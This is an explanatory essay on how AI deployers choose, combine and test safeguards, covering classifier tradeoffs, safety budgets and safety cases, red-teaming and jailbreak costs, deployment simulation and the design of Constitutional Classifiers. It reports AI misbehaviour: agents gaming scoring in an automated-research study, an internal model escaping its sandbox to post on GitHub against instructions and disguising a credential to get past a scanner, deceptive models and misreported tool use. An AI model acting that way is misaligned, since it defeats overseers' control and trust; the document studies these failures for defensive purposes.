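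A deployer should test each candidate safeguard on the attacks that its current safeguards miss, because the candidate that misses the fewest attacks on its own may not be the best addition. Suppose a deployer already has a classifier that misses 10% of attacks. Candidate A misses only 5%, but the classifier misses all of those too. Candidate B misses 20%, independently of the classifier. Adding A leaves 5% of attacks getting through, while adding B leaves 2%, so B is the better addition even though it is four times as likely to miss an attack when used alone.

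If a deployer blocks every request that either of two classifiers flags, the ideal pair would miss different attacks but wrongly block the same harmless requests. Two classifiers that each block a different 1% of harmless requests block 2% together, but if they block the same ones, the total stays at 1%. A deployer could instead block a request only when both classifiers flag it. If their errors are independent, this cuts false positives from 1% to 0.01%, but two classifiers that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss 19%. Cascades have a similar problem, because the second stage never checks an attack that the first one lets through.

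There is some evidence about which layers complement each other. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper on Anthropic's classifiers, reports that activation probes seem to pick up different signals than text classifiers do, and that combining the two improves performance. This makes sense, because a prompt that disguises harmful text may not disguise the main model's internal response to it. Dung and Mai are less optimistic about training methods. They compared seven alignment techniques, which are meant to make a model behave as its developers intend, against seven ways such techniques might fail, and tentatively concluded that the techniques share many of these weaknesses. But their analysis was theoretical and left out monitoring and access controls, so it can't show how well a typical deployer's layers work together.

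OpenAI says it judges at each stage of a model's development whether its combined protections are sufficient. During training, when it is less sure of the model's behaviour, it relies more on monitoring and on sandboxes, isolated environments meant to limit what a model can reach. The company learned from the Hugging Face breach that it could not rely on sandboxes alone.

### Better techniques and larger safety budgets

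So far the deployer in the example has been free to choose whatever gives the best result, but real companies have limited money, time and patience. *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, an essay from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, examines what happens when a developer will sacrifice only so much usefulness for safety. That limit is the developer's safety budget. The essay is mainly about the risk that misaligned AI systems take over, but its reasoning also applies to misuse.

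In this model, people who want more safety can either find techniques that provide more of it for the same sacrifice or persuade the developer to sacrifice more. Suppose the deployer in the worked example will accept false positives costing up to $5,000 a day. The broad classifier costs $10,000 a day, so the deployer picks the narrow one. Researchers might invent a classifier that catches 95% of attacks and blocks only 0.4% of harmless requests, which would cost $4,000 a day and fit the budget. Or safety staff might persuade the company to double its budget and run the original broad classifier. Either change would let the deployer catch the extra harmful request.

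The essay gives two reasons why a developer might behave like this. One is that it is a "rushed reasonable developer", which has the same beliefs and priorities as the person who wants more safety but is under pressure to move quickly. For example, it might think that a competitor a year behind would be much more dangerous in the lead. Such a developer will willingly adopt the safeguards that remove the most risk per unit of cost, so making safeguards less costly directly reduces risk. Better evidence also helps it focus on the right risks. Improving the developer's capabilities can also let it do more for safety, because a company with a larger lead has more room to slow down. According to the essay, this effect is weaker than it sounds because advances spread between companies.

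Under "limited political will", the developer cares less about the risk than the people pushing for safety do, but those people have some influence. For example, valuable employees might threaten to quit, and the company might agree to changes up to some total cost. If the employees choose the changes, they will pick the ones they think remove the most risk for that cost. The model therefore works well here too, and winning over more employees raises the total cost the company will accept.

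Comparing risk removed with cost imposed is a poor guide to which safeguards get adopted when the pressure comes from people with different beliefs or priorities, such as regulators, the public or poorly informed staff. A company that wants to satisfy its critics will choose whatever does so at the lowest cost, which may have little to do with risk. Outside risk assessors have to concentrate on what they can justify to their audience. Legislators who require particular safeguards have to choose them in advance, prefer those that outsiders can verify, and deal with company lobbying. In these cases there is no general budget for useful safety work, and a lower-cost technique might go unused because nobody is demanding it.

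The author thinks these cases are plausibly more important. The alternative is to judge each proposal partly by its political feasibility, which depends on its cost to the company but also on how easy it is to explain and check, and on who likes it. Safeguards that still work when a company adopts them half-heartedly also become more valuable. The author worries that taking the company's perspective has led people to think too much about cheap measures and too little about how to make companies change course.

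I expect most companies to fit both descriptions at different times. A safeguards team choosing a classifier threshold can often trade safety against usefulness directly, while a company responding to a scandal may care more about what it can announce. The essay has no data on how common each situation is, so the model is more useful for diagnosing a particular decision than for predicting what the industry will do.

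### Fixed standards and safety cases

The weakness of a safety budget is that the developer stops adding safeguards when it runs out, even if the remaining risk is terrible. With a fixed standard, the developer decides how safe the product must be and then pays whatever that costs, or doesn't release it. OpenAI's rule that it won't deploy a High model until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks is one such standard. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, found that developers' policies set conditions for halting development or deployment when mitigations are inadequate.

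In the worked example, a standard might allow no more than one missed harmful request a day. The broad classifier passes because it misses 0.5 a day, and the narrow one fails because it misses 1.5. The broad classifier's 95,000 extra false positives don't affect the decision. If several safeguards met the standard, the deployer could still compare the burdens they impose and choose the least burdensome.

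A safety case is a structured argument that a system meets such a standard, and OpenAI has begun to require one. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the method to safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy, but it doesn't extend this to companies that build products on someone else's model. With a safety budget, safety staff have to justify each new safeguard, whereas with a safety case, the people who want to proceed have to show that the system is safe enough.

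OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, says any frontier reinforcement learning run should require structured safety documentation before it continues. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding the results its developers want. 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a news report in Chinese, gives the details. Someone from another team writes a dissent report that looks for flaws in the argument, and the training team has to respond. Senior reviewers, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, can each veto the run. Training also pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time.

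These rules are unusually strong because one sceptical reviewer can stop a run that everyone else supports. But the reviewers all work for OpenAI, and The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that it can yet make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

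OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra gives some idea of what a developer can lose by keeping to a fixed standard. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done and pressed ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI hoped to reuse the underlying model for later ones. The decision is weaker evidence than it first appears that OpenAI would give up a good product for safety, because Sam Altman, its chief executive, treated it as fairly normal, since the model would not have been good for users. Holding back a model that customers loved but that failed the standard would be stronger evidence.

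Competition makes that test harder to pass. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, describes OpenAI's complaint that pausing training put it at a competitive disadvantage when it did not know whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. OpenAI wants shared standards that would require every company to prove its safeguards are adequate before its models cross a capability threshold. It did not say how to enforce these standards.

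I think fixed standards are easiest to defend for catastrophic harms. The probabilities are so uncertain that a company under commercial pressure could easily pick numbers that favour a launch, and a standard agreed in advance makes this harder. For common and recoverable harms, a fixed standard can be wasteful. If a missed request does $500 of harm, the standard in the worked example costs users $9,500 a day in extra false positives to prevent it. A standard as vague as "sufficiently minimized" may also be little stricter than a budget.

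### Using AI models to find and compare fixes

These methods all need good candidates to compare. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether AI agents could produce them. The work came out of an Anthropic fellowship programme and followed *A3*, in which Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) built an agent that automatically trained models to reduce problems such as sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear.

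Chen and colleagues gave agents powered by Claude Opus 4.8 ten alignment failures to fix, one at a time, including sycophancy, deception, compliance with jailbreaks and invasion of privacy. The models being fixed were small, mostly with 2 to 4 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). For each failure, one group of agents surveyed the research literature, then five others worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each of the five proposed a training method, waited for a monitor to approve its code, trained the model for about 30 minutes on a single GPU and received a score. The agents could see each other's results and build on them.

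The score measured how much the method closed the gap between the original model's performance and a perfect result, across three to five benchmarks for each failure. It combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which falls to zero if any one of them shows no improvement, so an agent couldn't score well by improving on only one. A method also failed if it clearly damaged the model's performance in general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions. The researchers kept a further safety benchmark hidden from the agents to check that the improvements were real.

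According to Anthropic's summary, the agents found improvements for all ten failures, closing between 26% and 96% of the gap. The leading methods also improved results on the hidden benchmarks, and the methods chosen for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Models trained with these methods did better than the untrained models in almost all of the simulated conversations used as a final test.

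Twenty-eight people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety had up to eight hours each and submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model usage, while the researchers paid people $150 an hour.

The comparison favored the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The agents tested and revised their methods repeatedly, while people had to submit an idea without seeing how it performed. The best automated score was also the highest of roughly 150, so luck inflated it somewhat. In Anthropic's most striking comparison, agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and people closed 20%, but those figures compare the best results of the automated searches with the average of six human proposals. Against the best human proposal, the agents' advantage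 was only 20%. The experiment is good evidence that cheap, repeated testing produces better fixes, but weak evidence that the agents have better ideas than people. A stronger comparison would give people the same GPUs and the same number of attempts.

The researchers also ran a test closer to a real product, in which Claude Sonnet 5 produced training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, and with only about 2,400 training examples, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. But it optimised the model against the same auditing tool that produced these scores, and both the training and the audit covered only ten failures. A company that replaced its full alignment training with this method would be taking a large risk.

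The main experiment didn't measure most of the drawbacks that matter to a deployer. None of its three capability tests is designed to detect over-refusal, so a fix for jailbreaks could have made a model refuse more harmless questions and still passed. In their tests on larger models and on Opus 4.8, the researchers did reject methods that increased over-refusal. A deployer using this approach should reject such methods from the beginning, and also test for the loss of anything else its users value.

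Agents can also exploit weaknesses in the scoring. The researchers caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of these agents resubmitted an unchanged method hoping for a luckier score, while others imitated the format of a benchmark or disguised a forbidden plan. None of these attempts became a reported result. The monitor relied partly on agents revealing their intentions in their written reasoning, which future models may not do.

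An earlier version of the paper was titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title sensibly drops "reliably" and limits the claim to well-characterised failures. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that much alignment research involves tasks that people can't easily check, so automated work could contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice. Benchmarks avoid some of this problem when a failure is easy to measure. A deployer could reasonably let agents search for a classifier with fewer false positives, since it can check the result against labelled requests. It has no comparable test for how much harm a missed biology request would do, so people would still have to estimate that harm, which is the most uncertain number in the comparison.

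## Testing a safeguard before and during deployment

The worked example used invented catch rates and false positive rates, but a real deployer has to measure its own. Its tests should measure both how much harm gets through the safeguard and how much legitimate use is lost. A good result on only one of these means little, because a safeguard can do perfectly on the first by blocking everything or on the second by blocking nothing.

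Deployers can't answer both questions well with any single method, mostly because attacks are rare and attackers adapt. They usually start with laboratory tests that need few resources and finish with tests with real users.

| Method | Harm that gets through | Legitimate use lost |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed test sets | Whether known attacks still work | Refusals of requests like those in the set |
| Red-teaming | How much effort a skilled attacker needs | Almost nothing |
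| Government testing | The same, from testers outside the company | Usually very little |
| Shadow deployment | Little, because attacks are rare | How often the safeguard would block real requests |
| Limited release | Failures that are common among the first users | Work that those users lose |
| Live monitoring | Misuse that the monitors can recognise | Blocks and complaints across all users |

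### Fixed test sets

A fixed test set is a list of prompts that a deployer runs against each new version of a model or safeguard. For harmful prompts, the usual measure is the attack success rate, the share that get a forbidden answer. One example is OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreaks, on which Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. Because the prompts stay the same, deployers can compare results across models and rerun old jailbreaks to check whether an update has undone an earlier fix.

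But attackers also use prompts outside the set. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) ran four families of automated attack on 7,826 harmful requests. The models blocked nearly all attacks that used a fixed disguise, and most of the successful attacks adapted over repeated attempts. A deployer that had tested only fixed disguises would have greatly overestimated how well the models resist attack.

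An attack success rate also depends on what the testers count. Suppose they try 100 versions of each of ten harmful requests, and one version of each gets through. The attack success rate is 1% per attempt and 100% per request. The per-request rate matters more if an attacker can keep trying, while the per-attempt rate matters more if the deployer bans accounts after a few failed attempts.

A test with no failures is also weaker evidence than it seems. If a safeguard blocks all 300 prompts in a test, its true failure rate on similar prompts could still be about 1%, because a safeguard with that failure rate would pass the test about 5% of the time. As a rule of thumb, no failures in n independent tries rules out failure rates above roughly 3/n, with 95% confidence. This rule doesn't cover an attacker who searches for prompts the testers missed. OpenAI added a similar warning to Astra's system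 card six days after publishing it, saying that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

### Over-refusal benchmarks

Fixed sets of prompts can also measure how often a safeguard blocks legitimate requests. Paul Röttger and colleagues released XSTest in 2023, when some chatbots were refusing questions that only sounded dangerous. It contains 250 safe prompts, such as how to kill (stop) a running Python process. It also has 200 unsafe prompts that resemble the safe ones, so a model can't get a perfect score by answering everything.

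Justin Cui and colleagues followed in 2024 with the much larger OR-Bench. They used language models to rewrite harmful prompts into about 80,000 harmless ones that a cautious model might still refuse, including roughly 1,000 especially difficult ones. They found that models rejecting more harmful prompts mostly rejected more harmless ones too, the tradeoff that OpenAI and SecureBio later measured for Astra.

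XSTest has only 250 harmless prompts, too few to compare good classifiers. The broad classifier in the worked example blocks 1% of harmless requests, but if XSTest's prompts were typical, it would still have about an 8% chance of blocking none of them. The narrow classifier would have about an 88% chance. OR-Bench is large enough to tell the two apart, but its prompts are also artificial. Both sets mainly test whether a model refuses harmless requests because of alarming words or topics. Neither is a sample of what virologists ask, so a classifier could pass both and still block a virologist's ordinary work.

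### Red-teaming and the effort to defeat a safeguard

Red-teamers watch how a safeguard responds and change their approach, as a real attacker would. Skilled testers often succeed eventually, so how long they take is more informative than whether they succeed. A common measure is the number of hours an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak, which works across most harmful requests in a domain.

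The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has studied more than 30 frontier systems. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, its testers had found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards they had tested. They also compared the safeguards of two models, released six months apart, on requests related to biological weapons. An expert defeated the first model's safeguards in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness. Defeating the second's took a new attack and more than seven hours, about 40 times the effort.

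How reassuring a given number of hours is depends on the threat model. AISI expects a novice to need far longer than its experts, so the second model's safeguards might have been a serious obstacle to the novice in Anthropic's policy, but they would barely slow down the well-funded team.

The time it takes to find a jailbreak can also mislead, because it measures only the first attacker's effort. Once someone publishes a jailbreak, others can copy it in minutes, as AISI's testers did with the first model. How quickly the deployer notices and fixes a jailbreak may therefore matter as much as how long it took to find. Even a successful jailbreak doesn't prove that the model is dangerous, because AISI measured whether the model complied, not whether a novice could use the answer.

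Testers may also be weaker than real attackers. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The highest estimate among the four models tested was more than a hundred times the lowest. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, and the testers found no universal jailbreak for either below an estimated $14,000. This is only a lower bound on the cost of an attack, and a criminal group that expects to earn millions could easily spend more.

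Developers can search for much longer with automated tools. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours, or about 80 years on a single chip, to look for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. These GPU hours are not comparable with AISI's hours, because a program might try millions of poor ideas in the time an expert takes to try a few good ones.

### What the UK AI Security Institute recommends and has found

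A government institute can repeat a company's tests without a commercial interest in the results. But it needs the company's cooperation to test a model before release, and the version it tests may differ from the one users get.

AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, published in February 2025, sets out five steps for developers:

1. State what the safeguards must achieve, including which attackers they have to stop and any assumptions.
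2. List the safeguards. They might block harmful answers, keep attackers from getting access, or keep the other safeguards working over time.
3. Gather evidence that they work, such as red-teaming and results on fixed test sets. Outsiders should either collect some of this evidence or review it.
4. Plan regular reassessments, since new jailbreaks can weaken a safeguard that once worked.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan together justify the claim in the first step.

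The first step is the most useful because it gives testers a claim they can try to disprove, such as "The safeguards must prevent a novice from getting help with a cyberattack." Testing a safeguard cannot show whether users follow a rule such as "Users may not use the model for cyberattacks." AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* followed in May 2025 with an example safety case that links test results to decisions. The five steps address only misuse prevention, so a deployer that follows them still has to measure lost legitimate use separately.

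AISI's results also show that progress depends heavily on which misuse a company chooses to protect against. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but only about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. More capable models weren't reliably safer either. When AISI compared models' scores on a difficult science test with their resistance to attack, the scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance.

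The gap between subjects may have narrowed since then. In a 2026 cyber evaluation, AISI's testers needed six hours to defeat the safeguards on GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. That is close to the best result for biology in the 2025 report, but a result from one model and one team of testers isn't strong evidence of a trend. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, and Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI could not verify the final fix. The six-hour result therefore applies to the earlier safeguards, and nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed how much better the new ones were.

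Expert hours may soon become a poor measure of a safeguard's strength. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If attackers can run the search by paying for computing time, they might spend very little to defeat a safeguard that takes a person a week. In November, AISI published a case study on tests of monitors, which look for misbehaviour by AI models themselves. It found that such a test can be misleading because of the choice of attack policy, the strategy the simulated attacker follows. A monitor that looks reliable against one strategy may fail against another.

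### Shadow deployment

Red-teaming shows very little about ordinary users. In a shadow deployment, the safeguard runs on live traffic and records what it would have blocked, but doesn't block anything. The main measure is the flag rate, the share of real requests the safeguard would have blocked.

When attacks are rare, the flag rate is almost the same as the false positive rate. Of the 10 million daily requests in the worked example, the broad classifier would flag about 100,000, nearly all of them harmless. Reviewers could confirm this by reading a few hundred flagged requests, and they would also learn what kinds of work the classifier would interrupt.

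Shadow deployment is much worse at finding the attacks that a classifier misses. The broad classifier misses one harmful request every two days, so reviewers would have to read about 20 million allowed requests to find one. Attackers also have no reason to adapt to a safeguard that isn't blocking them yet, so its catch rate may be higher in shadow mode than after launch.

A low flag rate can hide a large burden on a small group. Suppose the narrow classifier flags 5,000 requests a day, or 0.05% of the total, but all of them come from security professionals who together send 20,000 requests a day. The classifier would block a quarter of that group's requests. Changes in the flag rate are also hard to interpret. If the rate falls by half after launch, the classifier might have improved, harmless users might have given up, or attackers might have learned to evade the classifier.

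### OpenAI's study of the gap between tests and real use

Shadow deployment tests a new safeguard on the current model. Testing is harder before a new model launches, because nobody has used it yet. In 2026, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested a way round this in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, removed the last answer from each and had the new model write a replacement. Another model then graded the replacements for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including forbidden sexual content and lying about the use of tools. After each release, the researchers compared the predicted rates with the real ones. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

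The most important comparison was between the simulation and "Challenging Prompts", a set of real prompts that had previously caused misbehaviour. OpenAI uses these prompts in its system cards and launch decisions. Where the real rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by at least half between models, Challenging Prompts correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 7 of 13 cases, about as good as chance. The simulation was right in 12 of 13. Thirteen cases is a small sample, but this is a poor result for tests that help decide whether to launch a model. Hard prompts may still be useful for finding severe failures, but they seem to be an unreliable guide to how often ordinary users will encounter a failure.

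For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with a simpler prediction, that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score was no better, so the first of their three preregistered hypotheses failed. The simpler prediction did well partly because many of the rates hardly changed. The researchers fixed their GPT-5.4 predictions before looking at the real results, but they had updated their method after the model's release, which makes the test slightly less rigorous.

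OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that predictions were typically wrong by a factor of about 1.5 across all the models. The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser to do arithmetic and presents this as a web search. The real rate was 35.2 per 100,000 answers, about 21 times the predicted 1.7. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real product. They estimate that the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 with a perfect copy of the product.

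The study also found that models can often detect when they are being tested. GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of conversations from traditional tests as tests, often because of obvious clues such as exam-style questions, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with a real user, which would make the safeguards look more effective than they are.

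OpenAI says the method can't measure failures that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages, and in the worked example only one request in a million is harmful. A simulation is therefore useful for common problems such as lying about tools, but it can't replace red-teaming for a biological attack. The study excluded business customers, the API and OpenAI's coding agent from its ChatGPT data, so a company that builds on the model can't assume its own users will see the same rates.

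The study did not measure over-refusal. Over-refusal benchmarks may well have the same weakness as the Challenging Prompts, since researchers chose or wrote their prompts to be difficult, but checking this would require comparing the benchmarks with real traffic. OpenAI says the simulation could in principle predict any behaviour of a deployed model, and a deployer could use it to count unnecessary refusals.

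Outsiders can't easily check any of this because they don't have the private conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. In the main study, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 with recent private data to 2.44 with WildChat, which is surprisingly good for such old data. But errors were about 37 times larger for the kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to agents than for the others, so public data is least useful for the products that can do the most on their own.

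### Limited release and live monitoring

In a limited release, the developer first gives the model and its safeguards to a small group. Real people can respond to what the model does, unlike in a simulation, and a failure affects fewer of them than in a full release. But the first users may be employees or chosen customers, who are less likely to attack the product and more likely to excuse its failures. If 1,000 people use a model for a month without a serious incident, that is weak evidence of what will happen when a million members of the public use it.

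Developers continue live monitoring after the wider launch. They can count blocks, track suspicious accounts and look for failures that nobody thought to test for. OpenAI, for example, has used AI models to search past conversations for moments when a user's mood worsened, then checked whether the model the user was talking to had done something wrong. The same search could help find over-refusals, since users tend to get annoyed when they don't get an answer they need.

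Monitoring has to continue because the results keep changing. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a given misbehaviour often varied more while one model was in use than between models. Some of this variation probably came from OpenAI updating its instructions to the model, so a test on launch day may not describe the product a month later. But monitoring finds harm only after it has begun, and it misses anything the monitors don't recognise.

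### How OpenAI restored access to its long-horizon model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a limited internal release that went wrong. OpenAI had given some employees an unreleased model that could work on its own for very long periods and had already disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. The company's tests before the release had missed some of the model's worst behaviour.

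In one case, OpenAI told the model to work on a public contest to train a small language model efficiently. OpenAI told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat, but the contest's instructions said to submit them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then published its results on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it, and six successive record-breaking entries cited it. Nobody was hurt, but OpenAI couldn't make the information private again.

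In another case, the model tried to retrieve other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked the attempt because it used a login credential, so the model disguised the credential and tried again, openly explaining that it was doing this to get past the scanner. Each step could look acceptable on its own, so a safeguard that checked one action at a time was badly suited to stopping the whole plan.

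OpenAI responded by pausing all internal use of the model, including by employees whose sessions had caused no trouble. The company then built narrower protections. It turned the incidents into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks. It also added a monitor that reads the whole session and can pause it if the model seems to be getting around a restriction. The user can then inspect the session and let the model continue if the alarm was false.

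To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of past cases in which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions than before, and that those they missed were all low severity. OpenAI then restored limited access. After several weeks, it had seen no serious attempt to bypass the safeguards.

The sequence was sensible. The pause prevented further incidents while OpenAI worked out what had gone wrong, and the incidents gave it specific behaviour to target. The pause also caused relatively little disruption, because only a limited group inside the company was using the model. Pausing a public product would have interrupted far more people and probably met more resistance.

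The evidence that the new safeguards work is weaker. OpenAI doesn't say how many cases it replayed or what share of the misbehaviour the safeguards caught. If they caught 18 of 20 cases, the true catch rate could plausibly be from 68% to 99%, whereas 180 of 200 would narrow the range to about 85% to 94%. OpenAI also notes that the model didn't always repeat its original misbehaviour in a replay, so some of the improvement could be luck unless the company also replayed the cases without the new safeguards.

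The severity rating is also debatable. In one of the missed cases, the model ran a command that would have shut down every process it had permission to stop on that machine, but the command timed out first. Calling this low severity makes sense if OpenAI was judging what happened, but a safeguard should get little credit when a failure it missed was harmless only by accident. The replays also can't show how the safeguards will handle new kinds of misbehaviour, because OpenAI built the safeguards in response to the old kinds.

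OpenAI's only comments on lost legitimate use are that the first version was deliberately conservative and that the company has since been reducing unnecessary interruptions. It gives no false alarm rate and doesn't say how long the pause lasted or how much work employees lost. Since users can resume a session after a false alarm, OpenAI could publish how often they do, although some will have resumed sessions they should have stopped.

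## Making safeguards cheap and accurate enough for production

A safeguard can do well in tests and still cost too much to run on every request, or block too many harmless requests to be worth shipping. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, designed to stop universal jailbreaks for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, had both problems. Anthropic introduced them in early 2025 and followed with a much cheaper successor, Constitutional Classifiers++, in January 2026. It also published results for the designs it tried in between, so this safeguard's path to production is unusually easy to trace.

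According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the original classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but added 23.7% to computing costs and 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate for harmless requests. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, written by a team that included several of the original researchers, says these burdens had limited the original system's viability for deployment. At the worked example's 10 million requests a day, the higher refusal rate would mean about 38,000 more refusals a day.

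### From a written list to training data

The "constitution" is a plain-language list of what the classifier should allow and block. For example, it allows help with college chemistry homework but forbids help with making Schedule 1 chemicals, the most tightly controlled group under the treaty banning chemical weapons.

A classifier learns from labelled examples, so Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, who built the original version, had a language model write prompts and answers for each category on the list, using the category as the label. They also had the model translate examples into other languages and rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks, so the classifier wouldn't depend on particular wordings. To reduce over-refusal, they added harmless requests written by contractors. They then trained smaller language models than the one they were protecting to distinguish harmful content from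 harmless content.

The allowed content on the list matters as much as the forbidden content, because if every chemistry example in the training data were harmful, a classifier could score perfectly by blocking all chemistry. Including homework questions trains it to block a narrower range of requests. Anthropic can also change what the classifier blocks by editing the list and generating new examples, without collecting real requests for help with weapons. However, invented examples may not resemble what users send, and the researchers say that more representative training data could still improve the classifiers.

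### Judging answers together with their prompts

The original design paired an input classifier with an output classifier that had no access to the prompt. Testers found attacks that got past both, because a prompt and an answer can each look harmless alone but be clearly dangerous together.

The researchers replaced the pair with a single exchange classifier. It checks the prompt, then checks the answer in small batches as the main model writes it, using the whole conversation as context. The system stores its earlier calculations so it doesn't have to reprocess the prompt for every batch. The change needed no special training because Anthropic's standard input classifier worked well when it was given the answer too.

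In red-teaming, the exchange classifier had about half as many serious failures per attempt as the older pair. But it cost 50% more to run, because it used a classifier the size of Claude Haiku, Anthropic's small model, to check answers, while the older pair had used an even smaller model.

### Sending only suspicious exchanges to the larger classifier

They then put a smaller screening classifier in front of the exchange classifier to form a cascade. The average cost of a cascade is:

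cost per request = cost of screening + share escalated × cost of the larger classifier

Anthropic's screening classifier cost about a third as much as the larger one and sent about 10% of traffic to it. If the larger classifier costs 1 unit per request, the cascade costs 1/3 + 0.1, or about 0.43 units. The screening classifier's flags only trigger another check, so it can make many more false positives than a classifier that blocks requests. The researchers therefore set its threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks in their internal red-teaming data.

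The new system cost 5.4 times less than the exchange classifier alone, mainly because the researchers rebuilt the larger classifier on a newer model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and made the software around it more efficient. These changes alone made the classifier three times cheaper, and the cascade accounts for the remaining factor of about 1.8. A company that copied the two-stage design without the other changes would save much less.

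Screening accounted for about 77% of the remaining cost. Even if the cascade had escalated no requests, screening would still have cost a third of a unit per request. To save much more, Anthropic needed a way to screen traffic at almost no cost.

### Reading the model's internal states

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, the main model calculates thousands of numbers, called activations, at each of its layers. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score.

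The probe needs little compute because it reuses activations the main model has already computed. For Google's open model Gemma 3 27B, a probe that reads every layer needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running the smaller Gemma 3 4B as a separate classifier needs about 8 billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many.

Training a probe to stop an answer partway through is harder. Each training example has one label for the whole exchange, but the probe has to produce a score after every token. If two exchanges open with the same harmless paragraph and only one goes on to describe a weapon, that paragraph is labelled "harmful" once and "harmless" once. Ordinary training would then push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm throughout the paragraph.

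Anthropic's researchers avoided this by giving each token a different share of the training penalty:

share for a token = exp(token's score ÷ τ) ÷ sum of exp(score ÷ τ) over all tokens

A higher score means the probe rates harm as more likely. The parameter τ controls how strongly the penalty concentrates on the highest scores. The researchers set τ to 1, so if three tokens score −4, −4 and 3, the last one gets 99.8% of the weight.

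In a harmful exchange, most of the weight falls on the most suspicious tokens, so the probe incurs almost no penalty for treating the opening as harmless. In a harmless exchange, a confident false alarm receives most of the weight and a large penalty. The large penalty is appropriate because a single flag in production would cut off the rest of the answer.

The researchers also smoothed the scores so that one odd token wouldn't end a conversation. In training, they averaged each token's score with those of the 15 tokens before it. If one token scores 8 and the other 15 score −2, the average is about −1.4, so the spike has little effect. If all 16 tokens score 1, the average is higher because the evidence of harm is consistent. Much shorter or longer windows worked less well in tests. In production, Anthropic uses a running average that gives recent tokens more weight and requires storing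 only one number.

On about 7,000 exchanges recorded during red-teaming, the probe let through about 1.4% of attacks. When the researchers set the probe and two screening classifiers to flag 0.1% of WildChat conversations, the probe did better than the small classifier and almost as well as the larger one. But it flagged more harmless scientific requests. If Anthropic had let the probe block answers without another check, scientists would have had harmless requests blocked more often than the overall flag rate suggested.

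### Combining the scores

In the production system, the probe screens every exchange and escalates suspicious ones to a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combines their scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

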